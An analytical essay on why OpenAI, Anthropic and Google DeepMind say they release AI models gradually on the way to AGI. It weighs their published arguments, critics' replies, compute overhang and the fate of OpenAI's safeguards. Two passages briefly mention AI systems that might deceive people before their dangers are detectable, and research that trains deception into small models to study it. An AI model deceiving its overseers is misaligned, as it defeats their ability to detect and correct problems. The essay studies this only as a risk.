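# Why frontier AI developers say they release gradually on the way to AGI

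## What gradual release means and how to test the case for it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all working towards it and warn that it could do enormous damage, yet they keep releasing stronger models. Each has published an explanation of why. A large part of their case is that moving in steps is safer than reaching AGI all at once, because developers can find out what goes wrong with each model and fix it before building a slightly stronger one. Gradual release is the umbrella term for putting successively stronger models into use this way, rather than holding them all back until AGI is ready.

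The definition above comes from Google DeepMind's post *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which sounds like a higher bar. The technical paper behind the Google DeepMind post, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), concerns a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The choice of definition matters little here because the case for gradual release is about what happens on the way to AGI.

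A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The California law SB 53 uses a measurable threshold, applying the term to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### The forms that release takes

Staged release means releasing one model in parts or to widening groups over time. The standard example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released it in four versions. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.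 OpenAI planned to use findings from the smaller versions to guide decisions about the larger ones. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, and OpenAI monitored online forums for people planning abuse. It found some discussion of abuse but very little attempt to carry it out.

Developers can also stage a release by audience. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a model that stays on the developer's own servers and opens first to a few selected companies, then to more. If a flaw appears, the developer can update or withdraw every copy, and fewer people will have encountered it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes giving outside auditors and expert testers access before the general public. Both approaches depend on the developer keeping control of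 the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone who has it run the model. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion to a limited audience in 2022, but the weights leaked twelve days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing models gradually and learning from each release before the next. It spans generations of models, whereas staged release divides the release of a single model into steps. Restricted release means giving only chosen users access to a model or to its most dangerous abilities. It may be permanent or the first stage of a wider release, and outsiders often cannot tell which when it is announced.

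### Training, internal use and release

Training a model, using it internally and releasing it are separate decisions, although a developer has to train a model before releasing it and usually uses it internally too. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, as it explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It could have kept using the model for research without releasing it.

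Internal use, a developer's own use of a model before or without public release, differs from public release in ways that matter for safety. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two. Customers get a model with filters and trained refusals, through a metered and logged connection. Staff may get a version that complies with any request, and the company may let it write to experimental code or launch training runs. Public release also produces information that internal use does not, because users complain, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of release, since a company that uses its best model to build the next one decides in private what the public will get and when.

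So a reason for one of these activities is not automatically a reason for the others. If safety researchers can only study certain dangers in very large models, that is a reason to train large models, but selling them needs a further argument. Releasing a model makes sense if millions of users find faults that a company's testers miss, but this doesn't justify running an unreleased model inside the company for months, and may even count against it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to appear inside the developers first, and thought some might only ever be used there. In that case, the public could be adapting gradually to models well behind the most advanced ones.

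The law also separates release from internal use. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is testing. Separate clauses cover internal use. For example, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### The general argument

No developer sets out its case in quite this form, but the case for gradual release needs something like the following.

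1. Weaker AI systems show, in milder form, the problems that stronger ones will have.
2. The problems show early enough, before any system can do severe harm.
3. What people learn from the weaker systems still holds for the stronger ones.
4. Developers, governments and the public act on what they learn.
5. Rivals do not cancel the gain, whether by racing ahead while a careful developer stops to learn or by releasing what it holds back.

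If all five claims hold, a world that meets AI in steps is better prepared for AGI than one that meets it in a single day, but each claim can fail on its own. Anthropic warned in 2023 that some problems might arise only once systems are clever enough to deceive people, and that the worst situations could look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. This directly challenges the claim that weaker systems show the problems. OpenAI conceded in *How we think about safety and alignment* that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which qualifies the claim that lessons carry over.

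GPT-2 was a small test of the claim about rivals, and the result counts against it. Before OpenAI had finished its nine-month staged release, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues themselves concluded that secrecy would no longer work once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions, because motivated people could then replicate the rest. Little harm followed, as far as anyone could see, but mainly because the model was weak rather than because its release was staged.

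Developers can also learn only so much from release. Shah and colleagues valued wide use because users together are likely to discover abilities that the company overlooked. They also pointed out that nobody can wait until severe harms occur to decide how to prevent them. Learning by release suits mistakes that people can survive and correct. For other mistakes, a developer needs an earlier, milder warning sign, which the first two steps are supposed to provide.

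If sound, the five steps favour gradual release only over building AGI in secret and then unveiling it. They do not show that gradual release is better than building more slowly, or than training a model and leaving it unreleased while safety work catches up. A developer who wants that stronger conclusion has to argue for it separately, usually with a claim about what others would do in the meantime.

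The case for gradual release depends mainly on three assumptions. The first is that there will be enough warning time, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a danger and the point at which it can do severe harm. The second is that course correction is possible, meaning that developers can notice a problem, decide to act and fix it, if necessary by pausing or withdrawing a model. This requires that lessons from earlier releases apply to later ones, and that someone is willing to lose money by acting on them. The third assumption, about competitor behaviour, is that other developers will not undo what a careful developer gains.

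The first two belong together because the argument needs the warning time (W) to be longer than the time that course correction takes (C). Two years of warning is no use to an institution that takes three to respond. Competition can shorten W by speeding up progress, and lengthen C because any developer that pauses falls behind.

### Continuous progress and slow progress

Progress is continuous when capabilities follow a trend without sudden jumps, and slow when they take a long time to improve much. Progress can be both continuous and fast, but people often confuse continuous with slow, which weakens the case for gradual release.

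In an invented example, the first sign of a dangerous ability appears three doublings of capability before the ability becomes severe. If capability doubles every year, W is 36 months. If it doubles every month, W is 3 months. Neither curve has a jump, and the two would look identical if plotted without dates on the axis. If noticing, deciding and fixing takes 6 months, the fix comes 30 months early with yearly doubling and 3 months late with monthly doubling. Progress can also be slow on average and still give no warning, if ten years of almost no change are followed by one large leap.

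It matters what a developer measures continuity against. Shah and colleagues assume no large jumps in progress relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, but they explicitly don't assume a limit on how fast progress happens in calendar time. If AI systems start doing the research, those inputs can grow rapidly, and progress that is smooth relative to them becomes very fast in calendar time. A developer can still extrapolate from the current model to the next one and prepare for that one specifically. But legislatures passing laws and hospitals replacing software need calendar time, so they may not be able to keep up.

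The usual vocabulary makes this harder because "slow takeoff" has more than one meaning. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and is distinct from timelines, which are about how long it will be until such AI first arrives. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* begins with the complaint that people who argue for a slow or a fast takeoff turn out to mean quite different things by it. Another online essay is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, and the discussion there separates how fast AI improves by the calendar from how big the largest single jumps are. When a developer says it favours a slow takeoff, it helps to know whether it means slower improvement or smaller jumps.

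### Argued, asserted, silent

Three grades describe whether a developer has given reasons to believe an assumption. A claim is argued when the document gives reasons or evidence for it that could turn out wrong. It is asserted when the document states it without such support. A document is silent on a claim when its case needs the claim but does not state it, as when a company promises to pause at the first sign of danger and never mentions what its rivals would do during the pause. The grades do not measure truth, since an argued claim may be false and many asserted claims are correct.

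In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". This claim counts as argued because OpenAI gave reasons that a critic could check. It said a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. A critic could check, for example, whether legislatures ignore weak systems and respond only to strong ones.

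But the case for releasing models also depends on the claim that releasing them makes the transition gradual. OpenAI asserted this link in a single sentence and offered no separate support for it. In a narrow sense the link is obvious, since people who have used three weaker models will be less startled by the fourth. How gradual the transition is also depends on how fast the models improve, though, and release could speed that up by attracting money and competitors. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. It also argued that reaching AGI sooner would make a slow takeoff more likely, because less unused computing power would be available for a sudden leap. But that is a reason to build early, which a company could do without releasing anything.

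*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of OpenAI's thinking by two people outside the company, tries to fill the gap. It suggests that if one developer holds back, another will release something similar later, and the public will then face a bigger jump. That is a real argument, though it relies heavily on the assumption about competitors. One reader replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. The grade is based only on what OpenAI wrote, so this reconstruction does not affect it.

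The documents worth examining this way are those in which a developer explains its own reasons at length. Four set out a general view: OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). Anthropic's scaling policy, which dates from 2023, and its 2026 call for a slowdown cover when a developer should hold back. Developers also published reasons for the restricted releases and training pauses of 2026, where they had to act on those reasons.

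## OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond", February 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Planning for AGI and beyond* less than three months after the company released ChatGPT, which brought its models to a mass audience. Much of the short post states values, but Altman also argues in it for releasing AI in steps. He showed drafts to several outsiders before publishing, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Soares, who thought OpenAI was on course to get everyone killed, later published his comments next to the old and new wording, so readers can see what Altman changed.

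### The argument

OpenAI reasoned roughly as follows.

1. AGI could do enormous good and enormous harm, and stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable.
2. Nobody can plan for AGI in a vacuum, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.
3. People learn to handle powerful AI by using weaker versions of it, which leaves fewer situations where they have "one shot to get it right".
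4. Society needs time to adapt, and should do its adapting while the stakes are relatively low.
5. The best safety work comes from the most capable models, so safety and capabilities often have to advance together.

The conclusion is that OpenAI should build successively more powerful systems and put each into use, with more caution as AGI gets closer.

Altman only partly argues for the first premise, that stopping AGI development forever is neither possible nor desirable. His reason is the size of the benefits, which is relevant to whether stopping is desirable but not to whether it is possible. He also argues only against a permanent stop, which is easier than arguing against a temporary one, since someone who wants a ten-year delay can agree that development shouldn't stop forever.

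Altman supported the second premise with evidence, mostly in footnotes. OpenAI had not expected scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) to matter as much as it did, and then found that a nonprofit could not raise the money scaling required. It also at first thought it should release everything, and later decided this was wrong. Another footnote lists pleasant surprises, such as how well language models learn from human preferences. A later example appears in *Our principles*, where Altman (2026) called the company's old worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced" and credited that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

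The difficulty of prediction is a decent case against detailed planning, but it also weakens other parts of the argument. OpenAI still has to predict whether a lesson from one model will hold for the next and when a release will do more harm than good, and a company that forecasts badly will get these wrong too. Poor foresight is a reason to experiment when mistakes would do little harm and to keep wide safety margins when they could do a lot.

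Altman asserted the third premise, that experimenting on weak systems leaves fewer one-shot situations at the level of AGI, without giving a reason to believe it. He wrote that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, which is a reason to experiment but doesn't show that experiments on weak systems would have this effect. He did argue for the fourth premise, on adaptation, with the reasons already described.

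Altman argued the fifth premise only thinly. His example was the move from GPT-3, a raw text predictor, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Soares agreed that safety and capabilities are often connected, but thought capabilities had run far ahead. If progress stopped that day, he wrote, researchers would still have many years of useful work to do on existing models, such as working out what goes on inside them. Altman added a sentence to the published version, absent from the draft, that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, but he did not say how anyone would measure it.

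Scott Alexander raised a similar doubt soon afterwards in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. Safety researchers told him they were already fully occupied with existing models. One said the case for hurrying had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. A few private conversations don't settle much, but OpenAI's evidence, its experience with its own products, was not much broader.

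### Compute overhang

Altman also wrote that many people at OpenAI considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination, with AGI arriving soon and improving slowly from there. Most people who worry about AI would rather AGI came later. One of Altman's reasons for favoring an earlier arrival was compute overhang, which is computing power that AI developers could use but don't yet.

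The argument is that AGI should improve more slowly if it arrives early, while compute is scarce, which would give people longer to study it. A model's abilities depend on both its design and how much compute goes into it. Chips get cheaper and more plentiful whether or not anyone is building AGI, so if AI research lags, the available compute outgrows what the best models use. Whoever then finds the missing idea can apply it to all the unused compute at once, and abilities leap. If developers have already been using all the compute they can get, further growth has to wait for new chips and data centres.

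Suppose, as a made-up example, that the largest computer anyone can afford doubles in power every year. A developer who always trains on the largest one can only double its compute over the next year. If every developer stops training for three years and then resumes, they can move in a single step to a machine 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as powerful as the last one they used.

Alexander gave a longer version, guessing at OpenAI's reasoning without having asked the company. He suggested that heavy research now would use up the easy improvements in method, leaving compute as the bottleneck. Compute grows visibly, and it grows slowly because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to find $1 billion. If the easy improvements were still undiscovered, a somewhat superhuman AI could find them itself and become vastly superhuman on the same machines, perhaps before anyone noticed.

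The overhang claim is an argument, because it relies on a mechanism that could turn out not to work. Altman's other reason for preferring short timelines, that they are "more amenable to coordination", is closer to an assertion. The closest he came to supporting it was a footnote where he observed that AGI seems to need so much compute that the world will know who is working on it.

OpenAI's later spending is a fair test of the mechanism. In a letter to staff (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that making the company's services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. A year later he admitted that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looked weird. Interfax-Ukraine (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of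 $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation.

The argument holds up on idle compute. OpenAI complained in the same 2025 letter that it could not meet demand and had to limit customers' use, so it was not leaving compute unused. But takeoff was supposed to be slow because compute grows slowly, and OpenAI set about making it grow faster with money brought in by the success of its early models. If investors respond to each release by paying for much larger data centres, building early removes the overhang but also the slow growth in compute that was supposed to keep takeoff slow.

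A second problem is that a company can reassign machines that are busy serving customers. If it trained an AI capable of doing AI research, it could take computers away from its chatbot and use them to run many thousands of copies of that AI. This is effectively an overhang, and commercial success makes it larger.

OpenAI's best defence is that spending cannot keep multiplying. A company that spends $1 billion on compute could conceivably spend a hundred times as much a few years later, but a company that spends $1 trillion could not. Heavy spending before AGI therefore leaves less room for sudden growth after it. That may well be right, but it only helps if spending reaches its limit before AI becomes dangerous, and getting there sooner gives safety researchers less time. Altman had mentioned a more direct way to limit growth in the 2023 post, where he wrote that the most advanced developers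 might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models, though he gave no rate or date.

### Learning early, needing it late

Altman wanted people to work out what they want from AI while little is at stake. He thought a transition driven by AI that speeds up its own development might begin slowly, but he expected the last part to go "pretty quickly".

The two statements are compatible, but together they reveal a problem with the plan. Most of the learning happens in the slow early period, before the fast period when the most dangerous decisions come. Warning time could be long for a chatbot's faults but very short for those of a system that improves itself. The benefit of gradual release therefore depends on early lessons applying to later systems, which OpenAI conceded in 2025 was not certain.

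Altman wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe and that coordination among developers to slow down "at critical junctures" would likely be important. Warning time in the final, most dangerous stages would then come from an agreement among rivals, which is the least developed part of the plan, rather than from earlier releases of weaker models.

Altman gave no argument for his claim that stakes were low in 2023, though few people would have disputed it. He supported his claim about fast final stages by naming a cause. Gradual release depends most on dangers showing up in weak systems before strong ones can do severe harm, and he did not say whether they will.

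Soares agreed with Altman about the final stages. But he expected sharp changes that have almost nothing to do with whether a company deploys its models continuously, and he thought releasing weak systems would not help with the problems where people get only one try. He suspected the idea was a rationalization for continuing to do exciting work. Altman had written in the draft about deploying weaker systems to "avoid" a one-shot scenario. He changed the word to "minimize" in the published text but left the sentence about a gradual transition unchanged. Overall, it seemed to Soares that Altman had reworded the text to fit more views of the future without engaging with the arguments.

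A defender of OpenAI could reply that Soares said he was stating his disagreement about sharp changes, not arguing for it, so his comments give readers who expect smoother progress little reason to change their minds. Even if a leap is coming whatever companies release, experience with weaker models could still help with misuse, unemployment and other problems that arrive before it. And if the danger is that nobody will get to learn by trial and error, it makes sense to look for ways to make trial and error possible. One reader of Altman's post made roughly that last point, while doubting his motives. But these replies don't address the possibility that release brings the leap closer, which would do harm even if the leap stayed the same size.

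Alexander objected to the pace of OpenAI's releases. He wrote that someone who really wanted society to adapt in steps would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He thought nobody could believe that society had even partly adapted to any of them.

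Taken literally, his rule would prevent a second release, because society never finishes adapting. But OpenAI could have adopted a weaker version, such as a minimum interval between releases or a list of questions to answer before the next one. Altman described "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" but did not say what would delay a release.

### The promise to change plans

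OpenAI made its plan for gradual release conditional on the benefits and harms of deployment. The harms it said deployment might cause were empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. It wrote that the balance between these and the benefits "could shift, in which case we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

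The sentence contains no threshold, no way to measure the balance and no person or body responsible for deciding that it has shifted. Altman also didn't say what the changed plans would be. Soares told him that the draft, which ended at "change our plans", was too vague to follow and asked him to spell it out. Altman then added "around continuous deployment". This made the promise clearer but limited it to release, so OpenAI could keep it while training ever stronger models for internal use.

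Alexander compared the post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat, but keeps drilling until then. He asked whether threats become real at a single, easily noticed point, and whether a company that profits from overlooking that point would recognize it.

Alexander then acknowledged an objection. Warming does damage at every stage, whereas AI might do almost none until it reaches some level of ability, so building harmless chatbots first could be fine. The counterargument is that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they reduce the time left to prepare for superintelligence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters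 had overreacted, but his point holds even if the true loss was two years.

Specific thresholds can become outdated, which is a reason to leave them out. Thresholds set in 2019 would have focused on machine-written propaganda, which was the worry about GPT-2, and ones written in 2023 might have aged just as badly. This is a weaker excuse for not naming who would decide, because OpenAI could have said who would judge the balance, how often, and whether they would publish their reasons, without predicting anything about AI. Altman called for public standards on when to stop a training run, when a model is safe to release and when to withdraw one. These would have filled the gap, but he treated them as something for the world to develop and did not commit OpenAI to any in the meantime.

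The promise is therefore an assertion, though it had some substance, since OpenAI did pause training and hold back a model in 2026. The commitment to flexibility remains about as open-ended as it was. One of the five principles in Altman's 2026 statement is adaptability, which The Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business*, read as reserving the right to change course. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change. His example was a period in which OpenAI gives users less freedom in order to make society more resilient, but a company could use the same flexibility to relax its precautions.

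### Rivals

Altman listed a race among the possible harms of release but never explained why OpenAI's own releases would not start one. He made a commitment about the end of the race and hoped that developers would coordinate.

The commitment comes from the 2018 OpenAI Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but says a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

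No other large company had promised anything quite like it, and both critics approved. Alexander also asked who decides whether a project has a better-than-even chance, what AGI means, and which projects count as value-aligned. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer triggers in advance so that nobody could move them later. The promise is also in some tension with the Charter's statement that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, because a company that believes this will not easily conclude that a competitor should win.

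The clause also works only for a race with a single trustworthy project in the lead. It doesn't cover a reckless leader or a tie among four companies. By May 2025 Altman was describing "a world of many great AGI companies". If OpenAI stopped competing with one of those companies and joined it, the two would still be racing the others.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the clause is not among the five principles that Altman published that April, which OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda guide its work. Altman instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This suits a field with many developers better than the clause does, but it is weaker because it is an expectation and has no trigger. In both years, the claim that developers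 would coordinate when it mattered is only asserted.

Rivals' response to ChatGPT is better documented than what they might do near AGI. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and redirected teams to respond to ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft presented the new Bing a day later. Google already had language models capable of conversation, but after ChatGPT it thought it had to release one sooner. ChatGPT's effect on the pace of the underlying research is harder to establish, because spending on AI was already rising.

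Perhaps someone else would have released something similar anyway, as the defence mentioned earlier holds, but at least two capable companies were holding back before ChatGPT. Google had not opened its models to the general public as a chatbot, and Anthropic was still keeping Claude for research. Altman's theory was also that short timelines help coordination, but one reader argued at the time that ChatGPT had shortened timelines while making coordination harder.

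Alexander tried to construct the argument that OpenAI had left out. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones and can use that lead at any time by slowing down. Slowing down now would give safety researchers two more years with chatbots that say rude things. Slowing down when dangerous AI is close would give them two more years with systems that resemble the real threat, which would be more useful. On this argument, careful developers should go at full speed now and slow down later.

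He also made what he called the fire alarm argument, that at some point an AI will do something frightening enough to get governments and talented people working on the problem. He argued that it would be better for this to happen five years before the worst systems arrive than five months before, so going faster now is safer if it lengthens that interval.

Alexander doubted both arguments. The first depends on a company keeping its lead, which earlier leaders had failed to do. DeepMind thought it had a lasting lead, but OpenAI caught up. By his account, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had models comparable to OpenAI's GPT within months, and small startups matched its image generator, DALL-E, just as quickly. Both arguments also depend on companies starting to behave responsibly just when their products are most valuable, and on governments responding sensibly to a crisis.

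OpenAI's strongest reply is that early release may have led governments to do some of the preparation that Altman predicted. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before anyone had built AGI by most definitions, and legislators rarely regulate a technology that the public has never used. Nobody can show how much of this preparation was due to ChatGPT. Events have supported Alexander's argument about leads, and Altman came close to conceding it in his remark about many great AGI companies.

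Although Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company, he found the promise more believable from OpenAI than from ExxonMobil, because there are real arguments for being relaxed about weak AI and strict about strong AI. He also noted that OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding. He thought the post contained things that looked like commitments, some of which the public or even the courts might enforce, and he recommended thanking OpenAI for them and holding it to them. He added that other developers might follow OpenAI's example.

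### What became of the safeguards

Altman supported the argument by citing a cap on investors' returns, control by a nonprofit, and independent audits before release, all of which were meant to keep OpenAI honest. Soares and Alexander both counted such commitments in OpenAI's favour.

OpenAI has since removed its cap on investors' returns. In 2023 Altman said the cap removed the temptation to chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous", and was a way to share the benefits with society. The first reason is a real argument about incentives, although the cap was high. OpenAI had promised Microsoft a share of profits up to 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion, as a scholar of nonprofits recounted in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). Investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn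 the money into debt unless OpenAI moved to a structure with uncapped shares.

In the May 2025 letter published by OpenAI, Altman announced that the company would remove the cap. He wrote that it had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many companies in the field. That argument holds for his second 2023 reason for the cap, sharing the wealth, since a cap on one company does little for that when many are earning it. But his first reason was to reduce the temptation to release something dangerous. Competition increases that temptation, so the arrival of more rivals was a reason to keep the cap.

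The change took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold ordinary stock that grows in value with the company. Microsoft had about 27 percent, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had 26 percent. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its stake and warrant were together worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, presented this arrangement as a strength because commercial success will pay for philanthropy. It also means that the Foundation, which is responsible for overruling the profit motive, now shares in the profits.

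**The nonprofit kept control, at least formally.** The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit would retain control of the new for-profit company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release, according to the Delaware attorney general's statement, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that watches the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two states obtained. It considers the most important one to be the requirement that directors weigh only OpenAI's mission, not profit, when they decide on safety and security. That requirement is firmer than anything in the 2023 post. But Altman wrote in 2023 that the nonprofit could cancel OpenAI's obligations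 to shareholders if safety required it, and OpenAI's current description of its structure lists no such power.

It is unclear whether anyone will use these powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, which if anything supports Weissman's argument. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review by campaigners, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. The second, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline. He is a safety researcher and was one of the reviewers of Altman's 2023 draft.

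Some evidence suggests that safety can still cost OpenAI money. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, reported that the company had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because of safety concerns. It is unclear how much the Foundation had to do with that decision, and two months later OpenAI was raising $15 billion privately, with a listing expected in 2027.

**OpenAI has only partly adopted independent audits.** Altman wrote in 2023 that developers like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the company would say more later that year. He gave no reasons, though the claim is hardly controversial. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, from August 2025, cited a commitment to work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would evaluate its models for abilities that bear on national security.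 This is outside scrutiny by a competent body, but the commitment was voluntary and covered one class of danger. An ordinary audit would also examine whether the company's safeguards and procedures work. In 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI wrote to Newsom again and asked him to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, though its own reforms were still voluntary.

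## Anthropic's "Core views on AI safety", March 2023

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded in 2021, published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, about two weeks after Altman's post. Both companies expected fast progress, warned of catastrophe and thought that people have to learn about AI by working with it. But Altman mainly wanted society to adapt to AI by using it, while Anthropic was mainly concerned with what safety researchers could learn by working with it. Anthropic's argument supports building frontier models more strongly than OpenAI's does, but it gives almost no reason to sell them.

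### Why safety researchers need frontier models

Anthropic believed that rapid scientific progress is hard "without close contact with our object of study", which in AI safety means training models and testing them. It thought there were too many possible systems, failures and remedies to sort through by theory alone. As an example of theory going wrong, it cited the long-held assumption that neural networks might fail to learn because they would get stuck in local minima, which are mediocre solutions that no small adjustment improves. That assumption turned out to be a poor guide, and adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that fool a network, came as a surprise.

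Anthropic thought it would not be enough for researchers to study small, harmless models, because large models differ in kind from small ones, and the differences sometimes appear suddenly. It gave four more specific reasons.

1. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to correct its own answers using written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other.
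3. Researchers need to know how safety methods and safety properties change as models grow.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, which probably requires having one.

These reasons count as arguments because each could turn out to be wrong. The second is the easiest to check, because a model must be able to apply a principle before it can use one to correct itself. The first fits badly with the general case for gradual release, since a company could release weaker models for years without learning what it most needs to know. The fourth requires someone to build a dangerous system to prove that it is dangerous.

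Anthropic also proposed training traits such as deception into models too small to do harm, so that researchers could study these traits before they arose unprompted in more capable models. This weakens its case for working at the frontier, because at least some work on the most serious problems can begin without a frontier model. Soares's objection to OpenAI, that researchers had years of work to do on existing models, applies here too. Anthropic gave good reasons to think that some safety research needs the largest models, but did not show how much of that research needs them or how near the frontier a company has to stay.

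In *The Checklist* (2024), the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the period before human-level AI, subject to the company's safety rules. This was a personal view, though discussions with colleagues had shaped it. The frontier moves whenever anyone trains a better model, so a company with this priority has to keep training better models too, even if its researchers haven't finished studying the last one.

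### From research to release

An unreleased model satisfies all four reasons. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its researchers had to develop models internally because customer access is not enough for interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) or retraining.

For a while Anthropic acted accordingly, keeping the Claude it had trained in spring 2022 for research. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. Release would then do little harm, since the public already had something nearly as good. This doesn't explain what good release would do. Anthropic came closest to explaining that when it said that a safety-minded organization needs to know how to build new research into "real systems", and that other developers may invest more in safety if it makes models more useful. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic asserted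 them in passing.

"Core views on AI safety" did not mention money as a reason for release. A reader on one forum asked why Anthropic was deploying Claude, and thought it should say so if the purpose was to fund safety research. The following year, *The Checklist* did give a commercial reason. It favored releasing human-level systems widely and fairly quickly, so that others could benefit and "to keep ourselves viable as a business". It therefore said Anthropic should not settle for safety methods that work only in-house under heavy expert monitoring. A company's commercial needs thus affect which safety research it considers good enough, and its revenue pays for that research.

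Anthropic made a sacrifice by not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, when it could have won a great deal of attention and investment, and several readers gave it credit for that. But a company that waits for rivals to catch up lets them decide when it releases, and waiting only suits a company that is content to follow. By September 2026, Anthropic was no longer waiting for others to go first. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, described a model that "advances the frontier" in coding and other work, though Anthropic restricted the riskier version to vetted users.

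### How soon, and how suddenly

Anthropic thought researchers might not have long, and gave its figures in a footnote. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mostly from using about 250 times more computing power. Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times more than GPT-3. Based on trends in cost and spending, it expected roughly another 1,000-fold increase over the next five years, which is a fourfold increase each year, or a doubling every six months. This estimate was cautious by the standards of the mid-2010s, when computing power for the largest models grew tenfold a year, a rate that would produce a 100,000-fold increase over five years.

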